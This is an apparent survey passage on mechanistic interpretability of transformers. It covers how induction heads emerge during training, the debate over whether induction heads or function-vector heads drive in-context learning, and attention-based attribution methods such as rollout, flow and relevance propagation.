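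Their first theorem assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution, and that rotating the data leaves its distribution unchanged. The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of an item's vector, but under these assumptions 19 numbers describe them throughout training. In experiments, only three of the 19 ended up large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one matches the queried item to those items, and one copies the retrieved label to the output. These correspond closely to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found. A model that could change only these three numbers learned in almost the same way, but slightly faster.

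A second theorem gives the order in which the three parts emerge, under stronger assumptions. It assumes that only the three numbers can change, the input vectors are orthogonal, and the question is always about the last pair. Copying emerges first, after a time proportional to N. Matching comes second and attention to the previous token comes last, both after times proportional to N².

The previous-token head forms last, even though the induction head depends on it, because copying and matching can begin to develop without it. An untrained attention layer averages everything in the context, including the correct label, so copying that average to the output lowers the loss a little. The untrained first layer also mixes a little of each item into the label that follows it, which gives the second layer a faint signal to match on. Once copying and matching work, the first layer gets a strong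 gradient and quickly learns to attend to the previous token.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) replaces discrete tokens with random vectors drawn from a normal distribution, so there are no word statistics and nothing to memorise. The last vector, the query, correlates with one vector hidden in the context, and the correct answer is a noisy, linearly transformed copy of the vector after that one. The loss of transformers with 2 to 32 layers still plateaued and then dropped sharply, and whenever a model solved the task, its previous-token and induction scores rose as the loss dropped. The phase change therefore doesn't require natural language. Recurrent and state-space models, which process sequences without attention, got stuck at a higher loss even with 30 times as many training steps.

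Their theorem covers less than the experiments do, because it assumes that the previous-token head and the copying are fixed in advance and only the matching is trained. If training drives the loss to zero and some further technical conditions hold, the matching weights keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction approaches the one that separates the true match from the other positions by the widest margin, so nearly all the attention ends up on the correct position. This explains why matching becomes so sharp, but not the abrupt start, because two of the three parts are there from the beginning. Gonon and colleagues list the sudden drop in deeper transformers as an open question.

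### More than one phase change

In all these tasks the answer is somewhere in the context. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a setting where it need not be. They defined three tasks, each with its own labels for the same 64 classes of items. The model saw four item-label pairs from one task and then an item from a class not among them, so it had to work out which task applied and recall the label for that task.

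A two-layer model with one head per layer went through three stages, each with its own circuit. At first both layers attended only to the queried item, and the model recalled a label from its weights without information about the task, which gave 30 to 40% accuracy. Then the first layer began to attend to the labels in the context, and accuracy rose to about 75%. Finally the first layer joined each label to its item, much as a previous-token head would, and the second layer used these pairs, which brought accuracy to 100%.

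Minegishi and colleagues use a simpler version, with two tasks and a separate label for each item, to explain why the labels help without their items. Suppose the queried item has label 3 in one task and 7 in the other. If another item in the context already has label 7, the answer must be 3. They calculated the accuracy that this elimination would give, and trained models matched it almost exactly.

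With two heads per layer, the jumps in accuracy largely disappeared because different heads learned different circuits in parallel, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A smooth loss curve in a large language model is therefore poor evidence that its circuits formed gradually.

Several circuits can also compete to perform the same function. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes three possible induction circuits in a three-layer model with one head per layer, and follows 12 training runs with different random seeds to see which circuit the model ends up using.

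### Timing in language models

The results since the smeared-key experiment come from small models on artificial tasks. For language models, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for when induction heads emerge:

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens seen by then, B is the number of sequences in each update, and C is the context length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 820 million tokens but only 390 updates. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986.

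Model size made no significant difference, as Olsson and colleagues also found. But their window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens probably reflects their particular training setup.

The formula also conflicts with the theory. Muşat and colleagues proved that longer contexts delay induction heads in their toy model, but in language models the heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer. The likely reason is that the toy model learns only from its prediction at the last position, so a longer list just adds wrong answers. A language model predicts at every position, and longer texts contain more repetition to learn from.

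In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found that induction heads formed within roughly the first 2% of training in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. For OLMo 1B, which trains on about 2 million tokens per update, the formula would predict formation at less than 1 billion tokens, but the heads formed at 23 billion. Some of the gap may arise because Xu checked only about ten snapshots per model and counted a head only if its attention to the right token was at least 50 times a baseline.

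### The influence of training data

Repetition in the training text seems to make induction heads worth learning. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of text chunks in which a pair of adjacent tokens recurs. More repetition made the heads strengthen faster once they had appeared, but didn't significantly change when they appeared. When only 30% of chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed within the 1 billion tokens of training. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer either. In further experiments with artificial data, how often pairs recurred and how reliably they did so both mattered.

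Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads to individual pieces of training text. They used influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if one training sample counted for more. For a sample z and a single head, the score is:

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the loss on the sample, and f measures how well the head performs induction. Both gradients are taken only over that head's weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, corrects for curvature. In effect, the score compares how training on the sample changes the head's weights with how those weights would need to change to alter its induction behaviour.

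The highest-scoring samples were extremely repetitive: XML tags, LaTeX, program code, database rows and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues then retrained Pythia language models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the most influential samples (at most 10% of the data) made induction heads form later or more weakly, and duplicating these samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. Artificial data that imitated the repetitive patterns raised induction scores by 10 to 16%, and patterns taken from the smallest model also worked in the larger ones.

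The influential samples were spread evenly over training, so a few special documents did not set off the phase change. In the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from much earlier or later, and these still worked better than random samples. Induction scores kept rising even when they excluded 95% of the samples in that window from training. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the interventions. The evidence suggests that almost any text helps induction heads form, and that repetitive text helps them form faster.

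The token-loss difference rose and fell with the induction scores in these runs. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they accept that hidden confounders are possible. One possible confounder is that repetitive data also trains other mechanisms that exploit repetition.

### Fading and turnover

A 2023 study found that in-context learning sometimes fades if training goes on long enough. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines this in a classification task that a model can solve in two ways. The context always contains an example of the right class, so the model can look up the label there. Each example also keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorise the label instead.

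In this setting the model first learns to use the pairings in its context and later stops relying on them. It ends up with a hybrid strategy that uses stored labels but still depends on the context, rather than with pure memorisation. The two strategies share important parts of their circuits, so they help each other to form even though the hybrid eventually displaces the earlier one. This mix of cooperation and competition is called "coopetition".

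The fading result comes from a setting where memorising eventually becomes useful. Natural text keeps introducing new names and phrases, so a language model probably still needs to copy, and all three of Xu's models still had induction heads at the end of training. These were largely different from the early heads. Of all the heads in either the early or the final circuit, only about a third were in both. Some strong early heads weakened, while other heads began to perform induction late in training.

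Olsson and colleagues warned that a flat token-loss difference could hide this kind of change. Some of the fading heads became attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text. Xu's ablations indicate that these heads no longer contributed to induction. Others began attending to earlier copies of the current token. These no longer passed the test for induction heads, but the model's copying still depended on them.

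## How much in-context learning induction heads explain

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large language models. Exact copying is not enough to learn a task from a few examples, so their hypothesis relies on a looser version of the same circuit. Given the current token A, a head would find something similar to A earlier in the prompt, then raise the probability of something similar to what followed it. This resembles a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which bases its prediction about a new case on the most similar earlier one.

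They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, and much of the later disagreement comes down to that choice.

### The original evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for a weaker and a stronger claim:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
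| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence graded as causal comes from more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads in small models. In the attention-only models, induction heads seemed to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most of the other heads made the difference larger. A model can often predict a token from either general knowledge or context, so when an ablation damages its general knowledge, context can improve its predictions more. A model can therefore score higher on this measure of in-context learning by getting worse at predicting text.

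Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models have more heads and each ablation takes more compute, so the compute for a full set grows roughly with the 4/3 power of the number of parameters. Going from 13 million to 13 billion parameters multiplies it by about 10,000. For large models, the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning therefore rests mainly on the timing of the phase change and on extrapolation from small models. Other combinations of heads may also form during the phase change, and they considered this the most compelling alternative explanation for large models, which have more heads available to form such combinations.

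Another weakness is the measure of in-context learning, the token-loss difference, which barely varies with model size. Most of a larger model's advantage arises within the first ten tokens, which the measure leaves out. If the token-loss difference tracked the ability to learn tasks from examples, a two-layer model would be about as good at learning them as one with 13 billion parameters, which is very hard to believe.

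### Heads that translate and match patterns

To show that induction heads can do more than copy, Olsson and colleagues describe a head in layer 7 of their largest, 40-layer model that helps to translate between English, French and German. As the model works through a sentence, the head attends to the next word's counterpart in an earlier version of the sentence in another language. Its attention jumps back and forth where the word order differs. On repeated random tokens, the head scores 0.85 for prefix matching, so it qualifies as an induction head, but only 0.20 for copying. It doesn't always raise the probability of the right translation directly, perhaps because later layers have to process its output first.

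Another head matches abstract patterns. The team wrote lines from four templates, such as a month or a colour followed by an animal, and ended each line with a number for its template. When the model had to label "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word with the query. Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. With four templates, attention spread evenly over the earlier lines would put about 25% there. The head also scores high on the random-token tests, with 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying.

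One head may both copy literally and match words by meaning because copying is a special case of a more general operation, much as translating English into English is the same as repeating it. Or the head may copy literally when its input is token embeddings and match meanings when its input is the output of earlier layers, where an English word and its French equivalent might have similar vectors. Olsson and colleagues graded these examples as showing only that the hypothesis is plausible.

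### Ablations in trained language models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B could still learn from examples with induction heads removed. They ranked each model's heads by prefix matching and applied mean ablation to the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

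In one task, the prompt showed ten sequences of letters. Those with a repeating pattern, like "X H X H", were labelled "Foo", and random sequences were labelled "Bar". The intact Llama model labelled 91.3% of new sequences correctly, against 50% for guessing. Ablating the top 1% of induction heads reduced this to 59.7%, and ablating the top 3% reduced it to 51.5%. Ablating random heads instead reduced it only to 85.9% and 79.7%. InternLM2-20B lost less accuracy on this task, falling from 88.1% to about 73% with either 1% or 3% of induction heads ablated.

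On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of in-context learning as the improvement in accuracy from no examples to ten. When the task was judging whether a sentence is subjective, ablating induction heads that made up 1% of Llama's heads removed 63.8% of this benefit, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. For sentiment analysis, ablating the induction heads removed 113% of the benefit, so the model did worse with examples than without.

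They also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that makes them induction heads. For example, a colon could no longer attend to tokens that had followed earlier colons. In Llama this reduced performance nearly as much as ablating the top 1% of heads entirely, and in InternLM2-20B it usually reduced it more. The heads' contribution to these tasks therefore seems to depend on the induction pattern.

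These results seemed to strongly support the 2022 hypothesis, this time with few-shot accuracy as the measure, but a head could solve the letter tasks by finding a similar earlier sequence and copying its label. The answer is always "Foo" or "Bar", and both words are already in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova also point out that this kind of experiment can't show that induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

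### Function-vector heads

The main rival explanation is the function vector, which Todd et al. and Hendel et al. described independently. For example, when a prompt contains several pairs of opposites, some attention heads, called function-vector heads, write a vector that encodes roughly "give the opposite". Adding this vector while the model processes another prompt can make it produce opposites without any examples.

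Yin and Steinhardt compared them with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head in three steps:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task, each with ten example pairs and a query, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
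3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

As a formula, the function-vector score is:

S = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

In most of the models, adding the outputs of the top-scoring heads to a shuffled prompt restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling. Pythia 2.8B was the exception.

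Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by each score, and in seven of the 12 models no head was in both groups. In the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. Function-vector heads also tend to be in slightly later layers. But the scores are related. A typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of the heads in its model, and a typical induction head ranks similarly high by function-vector score. Ablating the top induction heads therefore tends to remove some of the function-vector mechanism too.

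When the team first ablated the top heads by each score, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, but removing induction heads still hurt it more than removing random heads. This agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. The team then repeated the experiment with "exclusion", skipping any induction head that was also in the top 2% by function-vector score, and any function-vector head that was also in the top 2% by induction score.

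When heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads were excluded from the ablations, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the gap between the two widened with model size. The effects were similar only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. The damage from removing induction heads in earlier ablations apparently came mostly from the heads that do both jobs.

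The token-loss difference gave almost the opposite result. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though this gap shrank as models grew. This resolves much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues, who measured the token-loss difference.

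Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their causal effect on few-shot tasks and induction heads for where they attend in random text. This probably favors function-vector heads when the two are compared on few-shot accuracy. The researchers reduced this bias by using different tasks for scoring and for most of the evaluation, but the tasks are still of the same general kind. Even so, removing up to 20% of the heads, starting with the strongest remaining induction heads, was about as harmless as removing random ones.

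Ablating a group of heads can also have a small effect because larger effects within the group cancel out. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) tested candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models, on tasks where the model must infer a rule about pairs of numbers, and found that some heads supported the correct answer while others suppressed it. Ablating the suppressing heads improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, on one of the tasks, ablating the supporting heads lowered the log-probability gap between the right and wrong answers by 0.25 nats, ablating the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and ablating both barely changed it. Wang did not run this test on induction heads, so some of them may help with few-shot tasks while others hurt performance.

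### Heads that change type

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the other direction.

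One explanation is that a model first learns to copy, and then some of the same heads develop a more powerful mechanism that replaces copying. This fits the finding that some induction heads turn into function-vector heads but not the reverse, though it doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Another explanation is that these heads do both induction and something else, and their induction scores fall only because their attention has become more varied. In that case, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, yet removing them hurts few-shot accuracy a lot. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation but present both as conjectures.

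Induction heads may matter early in training. Few-shot accuracy starts to rise at about the time they appear, roughly 15,000 steps before function-vector heads appear. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to test whether they are a stepping stone to function-vector heads.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues came close to that test by removing most of a model's incentive to learn induction. Their training method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the context. If "public static" has occurred once, predicting "static" after the next "public" does not reduce the loss. This excluded 31.7% of tokens from the loss.

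They trained one model with 1 billion parameters normally and another with HAPAX. After 5,000 steps, the normal model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%, so HAPAX reduced copying because of which tokens it ignored, not how many. Over the whole of training, 12 of the normal model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the HAPAX model, which also showed no sudden phase change.

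The team then tested both models on 34 tasks that require something other than copying, such as naming a capital city or translating a word. In some of these tasks, the right answer may appear in an example by coincidence, so they also ran a version in which no example had the same answer as the query.

| Average few-shot accuracy | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
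| Correct answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary model on standard prompts and better when copying couldn't help. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% once the examples no longer contained the answer. Some of what looks like learning a task from examples is therefore copying a label. This may also explain part of the difference between Crosbie and Shutova's results and Yin and Steinhardt's. The labels in Crosbie and Shutova's letter tasks always appear in the prompt, whereas many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require a word that isn't in the prompt.

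Function-vector heads still developed under HAPAX and still mattered for these tasks. If induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, a model apparently doesn't need many of them, or very strong ones. It may still need a few, because HAPAX weakened copying without eliminating it. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's. The models were also weak in absolute terms, averaging 4 to 6% accuracy on translation. The main comparison used a single random seed, though two further runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

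The token-loss difference jumped as usual in the ordinary model but got worse over training in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the difference from texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The jump in the ordinary model disappeared, and the two models became statistically indistinguishable. The jump that first linked induction heads to in-context learning therefore seems to have been largely an increase in copying.

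### Copying words and copying meanings

So far, the evidence against the 2022 hypothesis concerns heads that copy exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues had proposed a looser kind of copying, and Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that come closer to it. These concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, while token induction heads copy one token at a time.

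A tokenizer might split the bird name "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". To find concept heads, the team used a prompt that repeated a sequence of random tokens ending in such a word. They took a head's output just before the second "waxwing", inserted it at the same place in a scrambled prompt where the word had not occurred before, and measured whether the model became more likely to predict "ax" after "w". A head that carries only the next token would help the model predict "w", so one that also helps it predict "ax" is probably carrying the whole word. The heads that did this tended to attend to the last token of the earlier word, where models usually gather the meaning of a multi-token word.

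In Llama-2-7B, ablating each kind of head impaired a different kind of copying. Without its top token heads, the model could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate lists of words and give synonyms. Without its top concept heads, it was much worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense tokens. It could still copy lists of English words after either ablation, since either kind of head can do this. Results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

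When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked models to repeat a text exactly, the models paraphrased it instead. Llama-2-7B kept the meaning of a literary sentence mostly intact, but left out "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a four-line Python loop as one equivalent line.

This supports the idea that models do induction on meanings but complicates the claim that the same heads also copy literally. The top concept heads and the top token heads barely overlap, although a few heads seem to copy whatever comes next, token or word. A search based only on prefix matching would miss many concept heads, because they attend to the end of a word instead of the next token. Ablations that select heads by prefix matching, including those of Crosbie and Shutova and of Yin and Steinhardt, therefore don't measure the full contribution of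 induction on both tokens and meanings.

Concept heads are also related to function-vector heads. In both Llama models, the same head scores highest on both measures, though the correlation across all heads is weak. In translation, concept heads seem to carry the meaning of the word, while function-vector heads seem to carry the task, including which language to translate into. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model often responded with the Chinese word for "child". When they instead inserted the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

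*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives further evidence that encoding the task is not enough to produce the right answer. It tests Gemma 2-2B on two simple rules, ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second. Without examples, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time, and adding a function vector raised this to 86%. Disabling nine heads that read out the answer, with the vector still added, lowered it to 13%. Few-shot accuracy may depend on function-vector heads, but other heads still have to find the right word.

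### Patterns that depend on context

Some induction heads use the preceding tokens to choose among several earlier matches, for example when "San" has preceded both "Antonio" and "Francisco". *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studies how far this ability goes.

One experiment used sequences that repeated the same few tokens in several fixed orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in one order and "b" in another, so the model has to identify the current order. In a harder version, the orders occurred in fixed groups. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence, although the tokens were random and looked nothing like natural text.

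Some induction heads, mostly in later layers, learned over the course of the prompt to attend to the successor from the right order, while others, in earlier layers, kept attending to any successor. When Saanum and colleagues zero-ablated all the induction heads, the two smaller models predicted at chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

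The heads that adapt depend on earlier heads that carry information about the context. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one of these earlier heads looks like an ordinary previous-token head. Without it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but almost completely lost the ability to pick the right one among them. The team suggests that a chain of previous-token heads can carry information from further back, one step at a time.

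In these results, induction heads do much more than the minimal circuit, but the answer is still always a token that has already occurred. Saanum and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same circuit could learn abstract relationships from a few examples.

### When induction heads matter more

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how the model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design. The first is an ordinary 36-layer model. The second is a "grown" model, which starts with 4 layers and repeatedly duplicates a block of them during training until it also has 36. The third is a "looped" model, which runs one block of 8 layers twice on every input and so has fewer separate weights. All three trained on the same 100 billion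 tokens.

Growing a model by duplication also multiplies its induction heads. Ten of the twelve strongest in the final model were copied from two heads that were already strong when the model had only 4 layers. The copies trained separately after each duplication but kept their function.

Kapl and colleagues then repeated the ablations with exclusion. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more, and removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But when they removed a large share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the ordinary one. The architecture and training method therefore partly determine how much few-shot accuracy depends on induction heads.

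They also measured how much the loss rose at each position when they removed 9% of the heads. After the first few tokens, the effect of removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing as the context got longer. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens, but in the ordinary model function-vector heads stayed more important throughout.

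This last result shows that the token-loss difference is easy to misread. In the ordinary model, removing induction heads reduces the difference more, but removing function-vector heads worsens predictions more, even late in the context. Removing function-vector heads raises the loss by similar amounts at tokens 50 and 500, so most of the increase cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other.

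### The claim that survives

Language models rely heavily on induction heads to continue a pattern whose next token is already in the context. This is also true of models with several billion parameters. Bajaj and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B examples of 14-letter lists followed by exact repetitions, then asked them to repeat a new list. Removing induction heads impaired the models' copying more than removing random heads did. Such copying is useful in ordinary text, and it probably accounts for most of the sudden rise in the token-loss difference during training.

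The strong form of the 2022 hypothesis does not hold for few-shot accuracy. In conventionally trained models with more than 1 billion parameters, function-vector heads matter more than induction heads when the prompt demonstrates a task, and induction heads that aren't also function-vector heads have little measurable effect. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues likewise limit the causal claim to attention-only models, and describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex but based on the same principle of matching and retrieving. Concept heads fit that description, but nobody has yet measured how much in-context learning they account for across a wide range of tasks.

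## Estimating information flow from attention weights

Every forward pass produces attention weights, each for a particular pair of tokens, so they are a natural starting point for estimating which tokens mattered for a prediction. In 2019, researchers disagreed sharply about whether a high weight is good evidence that a token mattered. Most later methods start from the same weights and are designed to account for what the weights omit.

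### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested mainly models in which a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and a single attention layer averages the results. They reasoned that if attention explained the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction, and often found some. One negative review kept its score of 0.01 when the attention moved from "waste" to "was".

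Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the alternative attention weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention jointly with all its others. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and picked new weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

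Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while distributing attention differently. This worked, but the attention differed less from the original than when Jain and Wallace chose it separately for each text. They also passed the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On a task of recognising diabetes from hospital records, this network reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the imitating model's weights and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contained some information about which words matter, although on one of the four tasks the imitating model's weights worked just as well.

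Their conclusion depends on what an explanation is for. Attention can give an explanation that is plausible, meaning it makes sense to a person, but not faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its output. Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that attention patterns are good for generating hypotheses, which ablations must then test. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the attention layer's output, so that two sets of weights that produce the same output become identical. This resolves the objection that the weights aren't unique, but it doesn't show what later layers do with the output.

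In 2019, Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, and the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network had mixed the words together before the attention step, so that a high weight on "waste" was partly a weight on its neighbours. This matters especially for transformers, which mix their tokens again in every layer.

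### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed two methods to undo this mixing. Write Pₗ for the attention weights of layer l, averaged over its heads. To allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged, they average Pₗ with the identity matrix:

Aₗ = ½ Pₗ + ½ I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

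rollout = A_L A_{L−1} ⋯ A₁

The entry in row i and column j is the share of final position i that rollout attributes to input token j. It is the sum over all paths between the two, where each path contributes the product of its weights.

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from i to j:

flow(i, j) = the largest total flow f from i to j with 0 ≤ f(e) ≤ A(e) on every connection e

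The flow into each intermediate vector must equal the flow out, so a path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity connection allows. Flow takes far more computation, which grows as d²n⁴ for d layers and n tokens, compared with dn² for rollout.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. But on a model for judging sentiment, none of the three had a correlation with gradients above 0.14. Neither model had a causal mask. In models that do, early tokens receive more attention simply because more positions can attend to them, and both rollout and flow need a correction for this.

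### Rollout applied to START A B C A

We know the right answer for the induction circuit. Suppose the model has one head per layer, a previous-token head in the first and an induction head in the second, and we round the induction head's attention from the final A to B up to 1. In the second layer, rollout assigns half of the final position's credit to B's position and leaves the other half at the final position. In the first layer, it splits each half again between that position's own token and the one before it.

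| Token | Credit from rollout | Role in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| START | 0 | None |
| First A | 0.25 | Makes B the match |
| B | 0.25 | Supplies the content that the head copies |
| C | 0.25 | None |
| Final A | 0.25 | Supplies the query |

Rollout gives C as much credit as B because the previous-token head copied C to the final position, although nothing uses it there. The two As matter, but rollout credits them for the wrong reason. It treats the first A as content that moved to B's position and then to the end, whereas this A only influenced where the induction head attended.

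If we replace the induction head with one that always attends two places back, the attention weights on this sequence stay the same. Rollout therefore still gives the same four tokens a quarter each, although neither A now influences which token the head copies. Rollout tracks the movement of content but takes each attention pattern as given, so it misses an earlier head's effect on a later head's pattern. K-composition is such an effect. Attention flow also misses it, and gives the same four tokens 0.5 each.

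### Value-weighted attention

Rollout also assumes that equal weights move equal amounts of information. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a head adds up vectors, each scaled by its weight, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. They measured the length of what each token actually adds:

contribution of j to i = ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

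This is the attention weight times the size of the OV circuit's output, with b_V a learned constant. In BERT, a language model without a causal mask, many heads give a separator token very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors from this token were small, and tended to be smallest where the weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). Attending to the separator was apparently a way for the heads to add almost nothing to the output. An induction head that finds no match and attends to START behaves in much the same way, but rollout would count its attention weight as information flowing from START.

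The measure covers one layer at a time, and a vector's size is still only a proxy for how much later components use it. The copy of C at the final position could be a long vector and still have no effect if no later component reads the directions it occupies.

### Relevance propagation

A backward pass can take account of what later components read. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, starts with the logit to explain and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed:

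Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance that output j has already received. Apart from what constant terms absorb, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input relevance scores add up to the logit.

Attention complicates this because it multiplies two things that both depend on the input, the weights and the values. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept rollout's chain of matrices but changed what goes into it:

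Āₗ = I + mean over heads of (∇Aₗ ⊙ Rₗ)⁺

In this formula, Aₗ is a single head's attention matrix, ∇Aₗ is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to Aₗ, Rₗ is the relevance of Aₗ, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. Unlike rollout, this method gives a result that depends on the chosen class, but it discards evidence against that class.

Another approach treats the attention weights as constants and propagates relevance only through the values. In the worked example, the induction head added about 3.9 to the logit of B, and this approach assigns all of that to the B in the input. It correctly assigns nothing to C, but it also wrongly assigns nothing to the As.

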